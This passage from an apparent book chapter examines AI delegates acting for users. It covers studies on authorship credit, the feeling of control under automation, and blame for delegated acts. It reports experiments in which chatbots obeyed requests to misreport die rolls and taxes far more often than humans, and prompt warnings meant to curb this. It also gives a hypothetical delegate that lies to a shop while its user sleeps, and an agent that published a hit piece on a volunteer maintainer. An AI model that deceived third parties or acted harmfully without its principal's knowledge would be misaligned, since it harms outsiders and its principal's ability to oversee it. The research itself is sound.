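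The effect on credit seems to extend to pictures. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, a preprint by Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, describes two studies with 774 British participants. The researchers showed people identical paintings and said that an artist had made them by hand, with a standard image generator or with one trained on the artist's past work. Personalisation increased the credit people gave the artist, and the preprint reports that it also increased perceived authorship and commercial rights. Several researchers worked on both projects, so this is not an independent replication.

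### Would Joan's own letters count as endorsement?

Participants who gave Robin more credit were relying on something like past endorsement, the fourth condition that Otto's notebook meets. A general language model falls well short of this condition, because Joan has never seen most of the text it learned from. A model trained on her own letters seems to come closer, because she meant most of what she wrote in them.

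*Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* describes Panza, an assistant that writes emails in its user's style after training on the user's own mail. In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the academic writing of three of them. The results varied more in quality than those of ordinary GPT-3, but many were better in style and ideas. Training a model on someone's writing doesn't guarantee that it will sound like them, though. In *Generative AI model training*, the writer Jenny Hedley recalls that a small model she trained on about 280,000 words of her creative work sounded like an encyclopaedia.

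Even if the model imitates Joan perfectly, her endorsement of the letters it learned from doesn't extend to the new one it writes. Suppose she once told her sister, "You can stay as long as you like," and meant it. If the delegate writes the same sentence to Maureen, it uses words Joan has endorsed to make an offer she never made to Maureen. Otto's entry doesn't raise this problem, because the museum is on 53rd Street whoever asks. Joan's letters also contain things she never endorsed, such as the "No trouble at all!" she sent to a client who had ruined her weekend. A model trained on her mail learns that phrase as readily as the ones she meant.

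AUTOGEN included a fourth model, trained on the work of all three academics. Each sentence it learned from had an author who presumably believed it when he published it. But the model might draw on all three men's work to produce a new sentence that none of them believes.

A defender of extension could reply that nobody endorses their sentences in advance. When Joan writes by hand, the words come from habits of speech that she never consciously accepted, and they are still hers. This is a good reason not to require past endorsement of every new sentence. But the reply compares the model to a habit instead of a notebook, and Joan's own habits can respond to things she knows and the delegate doesn't. If she had heard that Frank and Maureen were separating, she would have hesitated as she wrote "your devoted husband". The delegate, unaware of the separation, would write the phrase in her style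 without hesitating.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo warn that it can be misleading to see a text as more authentic when the system has adapted to more of its user's life, though they think it is natural to do so. They point out that the company that tunes the model may also have tuned it to its own goals, and the user usually can't tell. A familiar style might make that harder to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who received personalised suggestions had about five percentage points more AI text in their writing. This may only mean that the suggestions were better, but Joan might also miss a sales pitch in her own voice more easily than one that sounded like an advertisement.

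The mention of the ladder has the best claim of anything in the condolence letter to Joan's past endorsement. She wrote to Frank about the ladder years ago and meant what she wrote, and the delegate could mention it only because she had. The delegate didn't need to be trained on her letters to do this. A general model could have found the same fact by looking up the old email, and Joan could have checked it against what she wrote. So a general model with access to her letters may meet the condition of past endorsement better than a model trained on them, even if its prose sounds nothing like hers.

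## The assisted pointer and the autopilot: experiments on the feeling of control

When Joan tapped "send" on the condolence letter, she probably felt that she was sending it, even though she hadn't written it. She can't have felt this when her delegate invited Maureen to lunch, because she didn't know about the invitation. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and they have studied it mostly by having people press a button that sets off a beep. The experiments closest to Joan's situation are those in which a machine does part of the job.

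### Ratings and time estimates

When people are asked to rate how far they feel in control, their answers depend on whether the question is about causing something or controlling it. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the example of someone trying to ride an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows that she is causing its movements but doesn't feel in control of them. People also give ratings after the event, when they know how it turned out and can work out what they must have done.

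In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) distinguish the judgement of agency from the feeling of agency. A person reaches the judgement by thinking about what happened. The feeling is a background impression that lets her know without thinking that, for example, she was the one who turned on a light.

Many researchers measure the feeling of control without asking people about it, using an effect that Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported in 2002. When people deliberately press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the two closer together in time than they are. When the movement is involuntary, they tend to judge them further apart. Haggard called the first effect intentional binding.

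Some researchers have participants watch a fast clock hand and report where it was at the press or the tone. Others ask them to guess the gap between the two in milliseconds, which is quicker but doesn't show whether the press seemed later or the tone earlier. In 2012, David Coyle and colleagues used the clock with 18 people, who heard a beep 250 milliseconds after they acted. When participants pressed a button, the gap seemed about 43 milliseconds shorter than it really was. When they tapped their own arm, it seemed about 109 milliseconds shorter. Coyle and colleagues concluded that people feel more agency when they use their skin as the button.

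That conclusion assumes that binding measures agency, which other researchers dispute. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to give people the same sights and sounds whether or not they acted, and found the same binding in both cases. They suggest that people may perceive causes and effects as closer together in time, even when the cause isn't their own action. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites several similar results and adds that when studies did find an effect of intention, it was rather small.

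Averages can also hide a lot of variation between people. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding*, examined individual participants in two datasets where the average showed the usual effect. In one, 15 of 35 people had a binding score for either the press or the tone that was in the opposite direction to that effect, and in the other, 11 of 20 did. Almost everyone feels that they are pressing a button when they press one, so these results are surprising if binding measures that feeling.

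The two kinds of measure don't reliably agree, either. Some studies have found that people with more binding also give higher ratings, and others have found no connection. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no relationship between binding and scores on a questionnaire about agency in about 80 people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because how someone feels in general may not match how she feels during one task. A change in binding is probably worth taking seriously when ratings change with it, but much less so when it is the only evidence.

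### Where the feeling might come from

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) explains the two main families of theory about the feeling of control. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. If Joan flicks a switch and the lamp comes on as she expected, she feels that she did it. That feeling is weaker if the radio comes on instead.

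Binding doesn't fit this model very well. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012) found in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* that binding was no stronger when people could predict which outcome their action would produce. Either the comparison matters less than the model implies or binding is a poor measure of its result, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

On cue-integration theories, the comparison is one cue among several, and the brain gives more weight to whichever cues are more reliable at the time. Other cues include how well the task went and what the person knows about the machine. Valérian Chambon and Haggard have emphasised a cue from before the action, how easily the person chose it. Joan may feel more in control when she picks her usual coffee at once than when she struggles to choose among twenty unfamiliar bags, even if her hand moves equally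 smoothly both times. Cues can also come after the action. In *It's Not My Fault*, binding was weaker when people's actions lost them money than when they won some or nothing changed.

The two families lead to different expectations about a delegate. If the feeling depended only on prediction, Joan could feel agency over an email her delegate sent only if she had a fair idea of what the delegate would do. If success also counts, she might feel some agency over an email that surprised her, provided it got her the refund.

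### A pointer that finds its target

In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues tested what happens when a computer helps. They had 24 people move a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they liked. Hitting the target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the participants estimated the delay. In some blocks of trials, the computer pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At the mild and medium settings, it helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At the highest setting, the pointer travelled to the target by itself once the person had started moving it.

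With no help, people underestimated the delay by about 17 milliseconds on average, and with mild help by about 16. With medium help they overestimated it by about 10 milliseconds, and with high help by about 5. Only the change from mild to medium help was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues suggested there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help people without taking away their sense of agency.

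There is little evidence for this idea, attractive as it is to designers. The change of about 26 milliseconds was small compared with the variation between people, and the overall test only just reached the usual threshold for significance. The experiment also relied on time estimates alone, and participants did not rate how much in control they felt.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

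Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, collected both time estimates and ratings. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised one in a simulator. Whenever another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The autopilot took over these steps one at a time.

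| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| 3 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| 4 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each additional step the autopilot took over, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings.

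People pressed the button at each of the first three levels and their answers still changed, so the button press can't explain all of this. Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and planning an action contribute to the feeling of control, as does comparing the result with a prediction afterwards. This fits Chambon and Haggard's emphasis on what happens before the act.

The ratings are hard to interpret because participants could see which steps the autopilot was doing, so someone who gave a lower rating may have been reporting that fact rather than a feeling. The time estimates avoid this problem but have others. At the highest level of automation there was no press to time from, so participants timed the delay from a light and a sound. Automation also made no significant difference at the shortest delay, and a wait may seem longer to someone who has had less to do.

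Berberian and colleagues were reassured by the close agreement between the two measures, which had an average correlation of −0.84. But they calculated each person's correlation from just four points, one for each level of automation. Any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, even if one is a sense of agency and the other is boredom.

### A joystick that gets better at its job

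Ueda and colleagues found an exception to the autopilot results, which suggest that people feel less in control the more a machine does. Their participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer secretly reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage in some trials and increased it in others. After each trial, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much control they had felt over the cursor and how well they had done.

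In the first experiment, with 30 people, a 33% reduction in error made them feel more in control than they did with no help. A 66% reduction didn't significantly increase their feeling of control. When the computer steered perfectly and ignored the joystick, people felt less in control than with no help, although they thought they had done better than in any other condition. In a second experiment, with another 30 people, reductions of 80%, 85% and 90% left people feeling about as much in control as they did with no help, and a 95% reduction made them feel less in control.

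The much-quoted figure of 90% means that the cursor was a tenth as far from the centre as the person's own steering would have put it, not that the computer did 90% of the work. People's feeling of control also didn't keep rising with assistance up to that level. They felt more in control than they did unaided only at the 33% level.

Ueda and colleagues explain the pattern with both kinds of theory. A little help improves the result without noticeably changing how the cursor responds, so people credit themselves with the improvement. With a lot of help, the cursor's path departs too far from the one their hands would have produced. Ueda and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Wen and others that fits this explanation. In that experiment, the computer kept a dot from moving away from its goal whatever keys people pressed, and people felt more in control of the dot than when it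 responded to every press. In a later experiment, this happened even when people knew about the help.

The participants had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. Supervising an autopilot is a very different task, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement with Berberian and colleagues. People who are constantly busy at a task can take more credit for doing it well than people who watch a machine choose a heading.

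### Help before and after a decision

The results might fit together if help leaves the feeling of control intact when it matches an intention the person already has, and weakens it when it comes before she has decided what to do. The mild pull on the pointer came after people had picked a target, and the joystick users already wanted the cursor at the centre, but the autopilot chose the heading before its user could.

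Some of the evidence supports this. At the second level of automation, people still set the heading and pressed the button themselves, yet they felt less in control than when they had also chosen the heading. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* reports a more striking case, though with only one participant. A brain–machine interface detected the participant's intention to make a hand movement and triggered the movement by electrical stimulation. The movement seemed to happen about 170 milliseconds earlier, and so closer to the intention, than when the machine triggered it at an arbitrary moment. Apparently, a person can still experience an intention and a movement as linked when a machine carries out the movement.

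But the timing of the decision can't be the whole explanation. The amount of help with carrying it out evidently matters too. Coyle's participants had picked their target at every level of help, but binding still disappeared at the medium level. The joystick users had the same goal throughout but still felt less in control at 95%. In the cockpit, the autopilot had already chosen the heading at the second level, so that choice can't explain why the feeling of control fell again at the third.

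Comparing autoplay with playlists raises the same difficulty outside the laboratory. Kai Lukoff and colleagues studied in 2021 how YouTube's design affects its users' sense of control, and Didion and colleagues cite their work for its contrast between curated playlists and autoplay. Someone who makes a playlist has decided what to watch, whereas autoplay may start a video before she has decided anything. Autoplay also leaves her with nothing to do, so if she feels less in control, either difference could be the cause.

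None of these experiments held the help constant and varied only when it arrived, which would be a better test. For example, Joan could think of a reply to her sister and then see the delegate propose the same one, or she could see the proposal before she had thought of anything. The hypothesis that the timing of the decision affects the feeling of control is reasonable and explains part of the data, but designers shouldn't treat it as established yet.

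### Telling a computer what to do

Joan's relation to her delegate is more like giving an order than steering with a joystick. Didion and colleagues (who include Coyle) studied orders with a simple computer game, using data from 47 people online. In some rounds the player chose a direction by pressing an arrow key. In others she could only press the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random. The computer then said "left" or "right" in a synthetic voice, and a ghost moved that way and won or lost ten points.

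Players judged the gap between their key press and the computer's voice to be about 42 milliseconds too short, after an adjustment for the gap's length. They showed no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement, and choosing the direction made no difference. But in their ratings, players who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the ghost to move, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't.

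Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response to an order but not over the final outcome, although they may judge afterwards that they caused it. They recommend designs that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility for what they order. Roland Pfister and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern between two people, in which a leader showed binding for a follower's button press but not for its result. If the explanation is right, it applies to orders given to people as well as to machines.

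The experiment supports the conclusion about judgement better than the one about feeling. Binding is supposed to link a person's own act to its effect, but the second gap ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and neither was the player's own act. The researchers never asked how long the gap between her key press and the movement seemed. In an earlier version with 35 people, the last gap even seemed longer than it was, so it didn't behave like an ordinary gap between act and effect, but the player may still have felt a connection between her order and its result.

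The ratings also matched the control players actually had, since pressing an arrow key gave them a say in the direction and pressing the space bar did not. This suggests that when Joan delegates a task, she will claim the outcome as her doing if she specified it ("get me back the $300") and be less inclined to if she didn't ("see if you can save me some money this month").

### Living with chatbots and agents

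In studies, people who use language models describe a broader kind of control than the feeling of having caused a movement. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Researchers at Google and a consultancy followed them in the spring of 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives, such as by getting through work faster, understanding their emotions or, in one case, fixing a door.

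Beacock and colleagues distinguish this from the sense of agency in the narrow meaning of direct control over actions and their consequences. One participant, whom they call Rhonda, shows how far the two can diverge. A chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, confirmed several times that it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She still said that using AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She felt more in control of her life as a whole, even though she had no control over the chatbot's work on the presentation.

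She may have been right about her life, but we can't tell from the study, which recorded what people believed. Beacock and colleagues warn that a boost to perceived agency may not lead to material gains or lasting abilities. They also recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so they probably missed people who had stopped using them because they felt helpless. Some participants had doubts too. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

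Other users describe sharing agency with the program. This is the main finding of *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), in which the balance between person and chatbot shifted over a conversation. One participant, whose mother had cancer, praised how the chatbot suggested what its user was likely to be feeling. If such a suggestion feels right, the user may not be able to tell whether it described the feeling or helped to produce it.

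In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tried to prevent a program from pre-empting its users. Before their system makes a picture, story or video, it shows how it has interpreted the request and asks about whatever is unclear. Eight colleagues tried it for half an hour. They rated its effect on their sense of agency at 4.09 on average, on a scale where 3 meant no change, and all eight said that its questions gave them more agency than the tools they normally used. Their willingness to call themselves the author was lower, at 2.75.

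These ratings are at most encouraging, because the study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and the researchers were testing their own system on colleagues. One participant's complaint is more informative. After choosing between the system's options at every step, this person no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. A program that consults people before it acts can therefore still shape their intentions, because it selects the options they consider.

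Of these recent studies, only the one by Pochampally and colleagues involved an agent that acted on the world. Besides objecting to the email it sent without showing them, 8 of the 20 students were surprised that it had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, though they liked the schedule. The students' regret over the email could mean that it felt either like their own careless act or like something done to them.

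### From half a second to overnight

The results on binding hardly apply to a delegate that spends three days pursuing a refund. In most of these experiments, the outcome came less than a second after the act, and in the cockpit it came after 2.25 seconds at most. Nobody could estimate three days to within 40 milliseconds. The method might work for the moment when Joan taps "approve" and a tick appears, but it would measure her feeling of control over the tick, not over the pursuit of the refund.

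The comparator model doesn't extend much further. It was meant to explain how people recognise the results of their own movements, and Joan makes no movement when the delegate writes to the shop. She may vaguely expect the shop to pay, but that is quite unlike the prediction a person makes when she pushes a joystick to the left.

Ratings can cover an errand of any length, so the patterns in them are more likely to carry over. People may well feel more responsible for results they specified, or take some credit for help that made them look good. But the people in the laboratory watched everything happen, whereas Joan learns of her refund from a notification. She has to judge whether it was her doing from what she remembers asking for, with little or no feeling of control to go on.

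A long errand also includes many separate acts. Joan might feel that she got her money back but not that she wrote the second, sharper email to the shop, much as Ludwig's investor intends to invest but doesn't intend each trade. A single rating wouldn't distinguish these two feelings. Didion and colleagues say they would need further evidence to show that their results apply to personal agents. An obvious next step would be to ask principals about particular acts their delegates performed while the principals were away.

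### From feeling to fact

If Joan said that everything her delegate did felt like her own doing, this would be weak evidence that it was part of her, because people can feel control they don't have. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and others, participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through its sleeves. Participants reported some sense of control over the other person's arms, especially when they heard an instruction before each movement.

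The same thing happened with Ueda's joystick. People's ratings of their control did not differ significantly between when the joystick was disconnected from the cursor and when it was connected but the computer was increasing their errors by 66%. They couldn't reliably tell having no control from having some control that worked badly.

A person can show binding even for someone else's action. Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall had pairs of people press buttons to set off a tone, with one person acting first. Only the person who acted first claimed to have caused the tone, but both showed binding. If binding revealed what was part of a person, each would briefly have become part of the other. Obhi and Hall suggest instead that the two formed a shared identity. That claim, like Hutchins's about the cockpit, is about the pair. When Obhi and Hall replaced one person with a computer, they didn't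 find the same binding.

People can also be in control without feeling it. Didion and colleagues note that in severe mental illness people may feel disconnected from their own thoughts and actions, but nobody concludes that the thoughts belong to someone else. A bank customer likewise controls her monthly standing order even if a payment goes out while she is asleep.

The feeling of control has some value as evidence. If it depends partly on whether events match a person's expectations, then suddenly losing it can be a warning. If Joan reads through her sent mail and it no longer feels like hers, the delegate may have changed, and she has a reason to check. Having the feeling is less informative, because good results can produce it by themselves. The cheap coffee from the supplier she objects to would feel like a sensible purchase until she read the label.

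A company could also produce the feeling of control deliberately. Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small part in a continuous task may be enough to preserve their sense of agency. This is probably good advice when the task is steering a machine. Joan's provider could apply it by letting her adjust some of the wording or a price limit. She might feel as much in control as if she had done the whole errand herself, no matter whose objective had guided the rest.

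## The reported die roll: moral responsibility for what a delegate does

Suppose the shop turns down Joan's claim for $300 on her television, and she tells her delegate to get the money "however you can". While she sleeps, it falsely tells the shop that the screen arrived cracked, and the shop refunds her. Joan didn't tell the delegate to lie and didn't feel that she was lying. Whether she is to blame depends partly on what she thought "however you can" might lead to. Experiments suggest that people ask for more dishonesty when they can do it without saying so outright.

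### Cheating for a few cents

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave participants in the United States a task that psychologists have long used to measure cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

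In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 597 people either to report the die rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple program to do it.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
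| A program that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports, which are honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those with a program choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use the vaguer methods, examples or the dial. That didn't happen, but people who used those methods cheated more.

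Köbis and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to think that she told a machine to lie. That can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. A person who writes "when the roll is 2, report 6" can't plausibly deny telling the machine to lie. Delegating the report may be enough to make cheating easier.

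The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But they weren't choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, while chance would predict one in six. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves instead of sorting people into categories.

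The goal in this task is also less vague than it looks. There is no honest way to earn more than 35 cents, so "maximize profit" is an instruction to lie without saying so. Joan's instruction is different because a delegate might get her $300 honestly, for example by finding a price-match policy. The experiment shows that people will use a vague goal to get a lie they want, but not that everyone who sets a vague goal wants a lie.

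### Delegates that do as they are told

Most principals instruct an AI delegate in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human and for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than the human. Some people were blunt, while others hinted, like the one quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), who told the machine to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

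The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Both the people and GPT-4 almost always reported honestly when the instructions asked them to. When the instructions asked for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. The difference remained when people received the instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for people.

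In a version about tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, human delegates complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. Each refused outright, by declaring the full income, in 35% of cases. The difference was that human delegates compromised by hiding part of the income in 39% of cases, which GPT-4 did in only 4%.

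This obedience makes a delegate a better candidate than a human secretary for being part of its principal's extended self, but it also removes a person who might have objected. If Joan had asked her lawyer, Ruth, to get the refund by any means, Ruth might well have refused to invent a cracked screen.

Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings meant to make GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 less compliant. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, another was a statement that inaccurate die-roll reports are dishonest, and the last was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message.

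Without a warning, Llama obeyed 79% of requests for full cheating and the other models obeyed 98%. Any of the warnings, in either position, made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three still cheated more often than not, unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the participant's message. Someone would have to write such a prohibition for each new task, which is impractical for a delegate that might be given any task. In the tax task, the other warnings also worked fairly well at the end of the message, except on Llama. Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how often a current delegate would obey.

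### What Joan knew, what she controlled and what she owned

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for something only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had control over it. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control is especially influential, add that the process that produced the action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. She makes the process her own, roughly, by accepting that others may fairly praise or blame her for what she does through it.

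Whether Joan is to blame for the lie depends on what she knew. If she suspected that the delegate would lie and chose her words so that she wouldn't have to ask for it, she knew enough to share the blame, much like the participant who wouldn't be too sad to earn more. If lying never crossed her mind, but she had seen the delegate exaggerate before, she was careless not to consider it. If it had been truthful for a year and she had told it to stay truthful, she may not be to blame at all. She would still have to return the money once she found out, and would be to blame if she kept it.

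She had no control over the sentence about the screen because she didn't see it, but she controlled how much the delegate could do without her. She could have asked to read its emails before it sent them, or told it to make only claims she had confirmed. She had less control than someone who types a lie, but more than someone whose account a hacker has taken over.

The ownership condition is harder to apply. Joan has used the delegate for months and accepted the refunds it got her, so she may well have accepted responsibility for how it gets them. But Fischer and Ravizza were asking what makes the result of a process such as a habit a person's own action, and accepting responsibility isn't always enough. A dog's owner can accept responsibility for whatever her dog does, but if it bites a neighbour, the bite isn't her action. Similarly, Joan might have to answer for the delegate's email without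 having told the lie herself.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for some of the harm that learning machines do. Normally, an operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results by using the machine. If a defect makes it do something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

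Matthias thinks neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what a machine that learns in use will do, because it changes the rules it works by. He imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. If neither the parents nor the manufacturer had enough control over the dog, it would be unjust to blame them. He calls this a responsibility gap.

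He seems to require more foresight for blame than we usually do. The owner of a real dog can't predict which child it will bite, but she is to blame if she knows that it bites and lets it loose in a playground. She only has to foresee the kind of harm it might do. The standard reply to Matthias therefore traces blame to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drive after drinking. *Responsibility gaps*, a set of course notes on AI ethics, makes the same point about an army commander who deploys a killer robot knowing that it might commit a war crime.

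We can trace blame back to an earlier choice only if the person knew enough when she made it. The parents in Matthias's example had no reason to expect a toy dog to teach itself to gallop. Joan has less excuse, because there are now many reports of agents exceeding their instructions. The gap may therefore shrink as people learn what delegates tend to do. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, also start from the limits on predicting learning robots, but ask how policies for assigning responsibility should account for them.

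The reply doesn't close the gap completely, though. If Joan was only careless, tracing makes her responsible for carelessness, but the email looks like a deliberate lie. So there may be nobody to blame for deliberately lying to the shop, which is uncomfortable. Matthias points out that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, we accept that no one is responsible and share the cost.

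The opposite danger is blaming someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and similarly the nearest person can take the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. Suppose Joan's delegate had asked her, "Send follow-up about refund?" and she had tapped "yes". The company could cite the tap as proof that she had authorised the lie, although the question didn't mention a cracked screen. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she learned from the question and what she could easily have checked.

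Tracing can make this danger worse. Someone always switched the machine on, so we can always find an earlier human choice, and the user's is often the easiest to find. But the company also made choices when it trained the model and decided how much an approval request would show. If we trace the lie to Joan's instruction, we should also trace it to the company's decisions.

### If the delegate is part of her, did she lie?

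Anyone who thinks the delegate is part of Joan faces a dilemma about the cracked screen. If it is part of her, she seems to have lied to the shop, just as if she had typed the email herself. If she can truthfully say that the software did it and she didn't, the software seems not to be part of her, even when it saves her money.

A defender of extension can reply that people also disown things that come from their own heads, yet nobody concludes that their brains aren't part of them. Joan might send her boss a rude joke she meant to text to her sister. A man with a compulsion might check the stove for the tenth time, though he hates doing it. Someone who is normally gentle might shout at a waiter and say afterwards, "That wasn't me."

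But these people accept that they did it. The man who shouted means that the outburst gives a false impression of him, and he still owes the waiter an apology. Joan sent the joke to her boss, and her excuse is that she didn't mean to. The man with the compulsion has the best excuse, because knowing the stove is off doesn't stop him, but he would still say that he had checked it again. "The software did it" is a different kind of claim from these excuses, because it means that Joan didn't lie at all.

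When a doctor taps Joan's knee and her leg kicks, she can disown the reflex in this stronger sense. Not everything a part of Joan does is something she does, so the dilemma fails against someone who claims only that the delegate is part of her.

It is more of a problem for extended agency. The delegate considered several ways of getting the money and chose one, so it is not much like a knee. If its choice of a good bag of coffee counts as Joan's, its choice of a useful lie should too. A defender of extended agency could say that Joan has an excuse for the lie, but not that the lie wasn't hers.

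A defender could accept this and say that Joan lied without knowing it. People can act on motives they are unaware of, as when an employer doesn't notice that prejudice affects whom she hires. This is consistent, but it seems to misdescribe what Joan did wrong. A liar normally says something she believes to be false. Joan knew the screen was fine, but she hadn't said anything about it. Her fault was giving the delegate too much freedom and not checking what it wrote. The embedded view lets us describe that fault directly, whereas a defender of the extended view first has to attribute a lie to her and then excuse her for it.

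A person could also disown an act because the delegate wasn't working as it usually does, much as someone might blame a fever for what she said while delirious. This would be a fair excuse if an update had made a truthful delegate dishonest, but not if the delegate had used the same persuasive methods all along and Joan objected only when they went wrong.

### When harm feels like competence

Köbis and colleagues think that delegation makes cheating easier partly because it puts distance between people and what they do. An unpublished draft from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, suggests that closeness could also be dangerous. Its hypothesis is that when an agent fits someone very well, its harmful acts feel like her own competence, so she doesn't examine them. Nobody has tested this yet. (The draft uses "proxy agency" for the experience of an AI's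 acts as one's own, which is different from authorising someone to act.)

In the draft's main example, an investor uses a trading agent that has learned from three years of her transactions. Her returns match her targets, and she approves everything it does. But it has begun to profit from rarely traded securities in a way that systematically disadvantages less informed investors. She may be able to see the trades, but they look to her like "my competent strategy", so it doesn't occur to her to stop them.

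The reasoning is that people don't morally assess everything they do. A driver is fully aware of changing lanes but doesn't ask whether each change is ethical. People start to ask such questions when something clashes with their wishes or values, and a well-personalised agent produces fewer clashes. The draft concludes that the investor is less likely to exercise her responsibility when it matters, not that she is less responsible.

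The draft makes three predictions:

1. With an ordinary agent, people will feel less in control as it does more. With a personalised one, the feeling will first rise or hold steady, and fall only when the agent acts almost alone. It should be strongest when the agent suggests or drafts actions and the person can still refuse them.
2. When a personalised agent begins to do harm, people will go on feeling that its acts are theirs, and some time will pass before they step in. If they step in as soon as the harm starts, or lose the feeling before then, the hypothesis is wrong.
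3. Retraining the agent so that it is less inclined to do harm will reduce people's feeling of control less than warnings or blocked actions will.

The first prediction is too permissive. According to the draft, the feeling of control may not fall at all if a fully autonomous agent stays easy to understand and interrupt, and this would not be a problem for the theory. The second is a much better test, because it predicts that people will feel like the author of what an agent does and still fail to intervene. Distance alone wouldn't produce this combination, since people who feel distant from an agent's actions should feel less like their author.

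Zhang and colleagues' study gives some evidence for the first step of the hypothesis, since personalised suggestions made people feel slightly more ownership of what they wrote. But the writing was harmless, so we can't tell whether they would have been slower to notice something wrong. They might even have been quicker, since people may check more carefully what feels like their own work. The draft accepts that a feeling of ownership shouldn't slow people down when the harm is vivid or the victim is identifiable. If the draft is right, Joan is more likely to miss a slightly misleading claim in her usual friendly style than an invented cracked screen.

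### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, who wasn't its principal. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw and called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to make the software faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had set that task aside for beginners to learn from.

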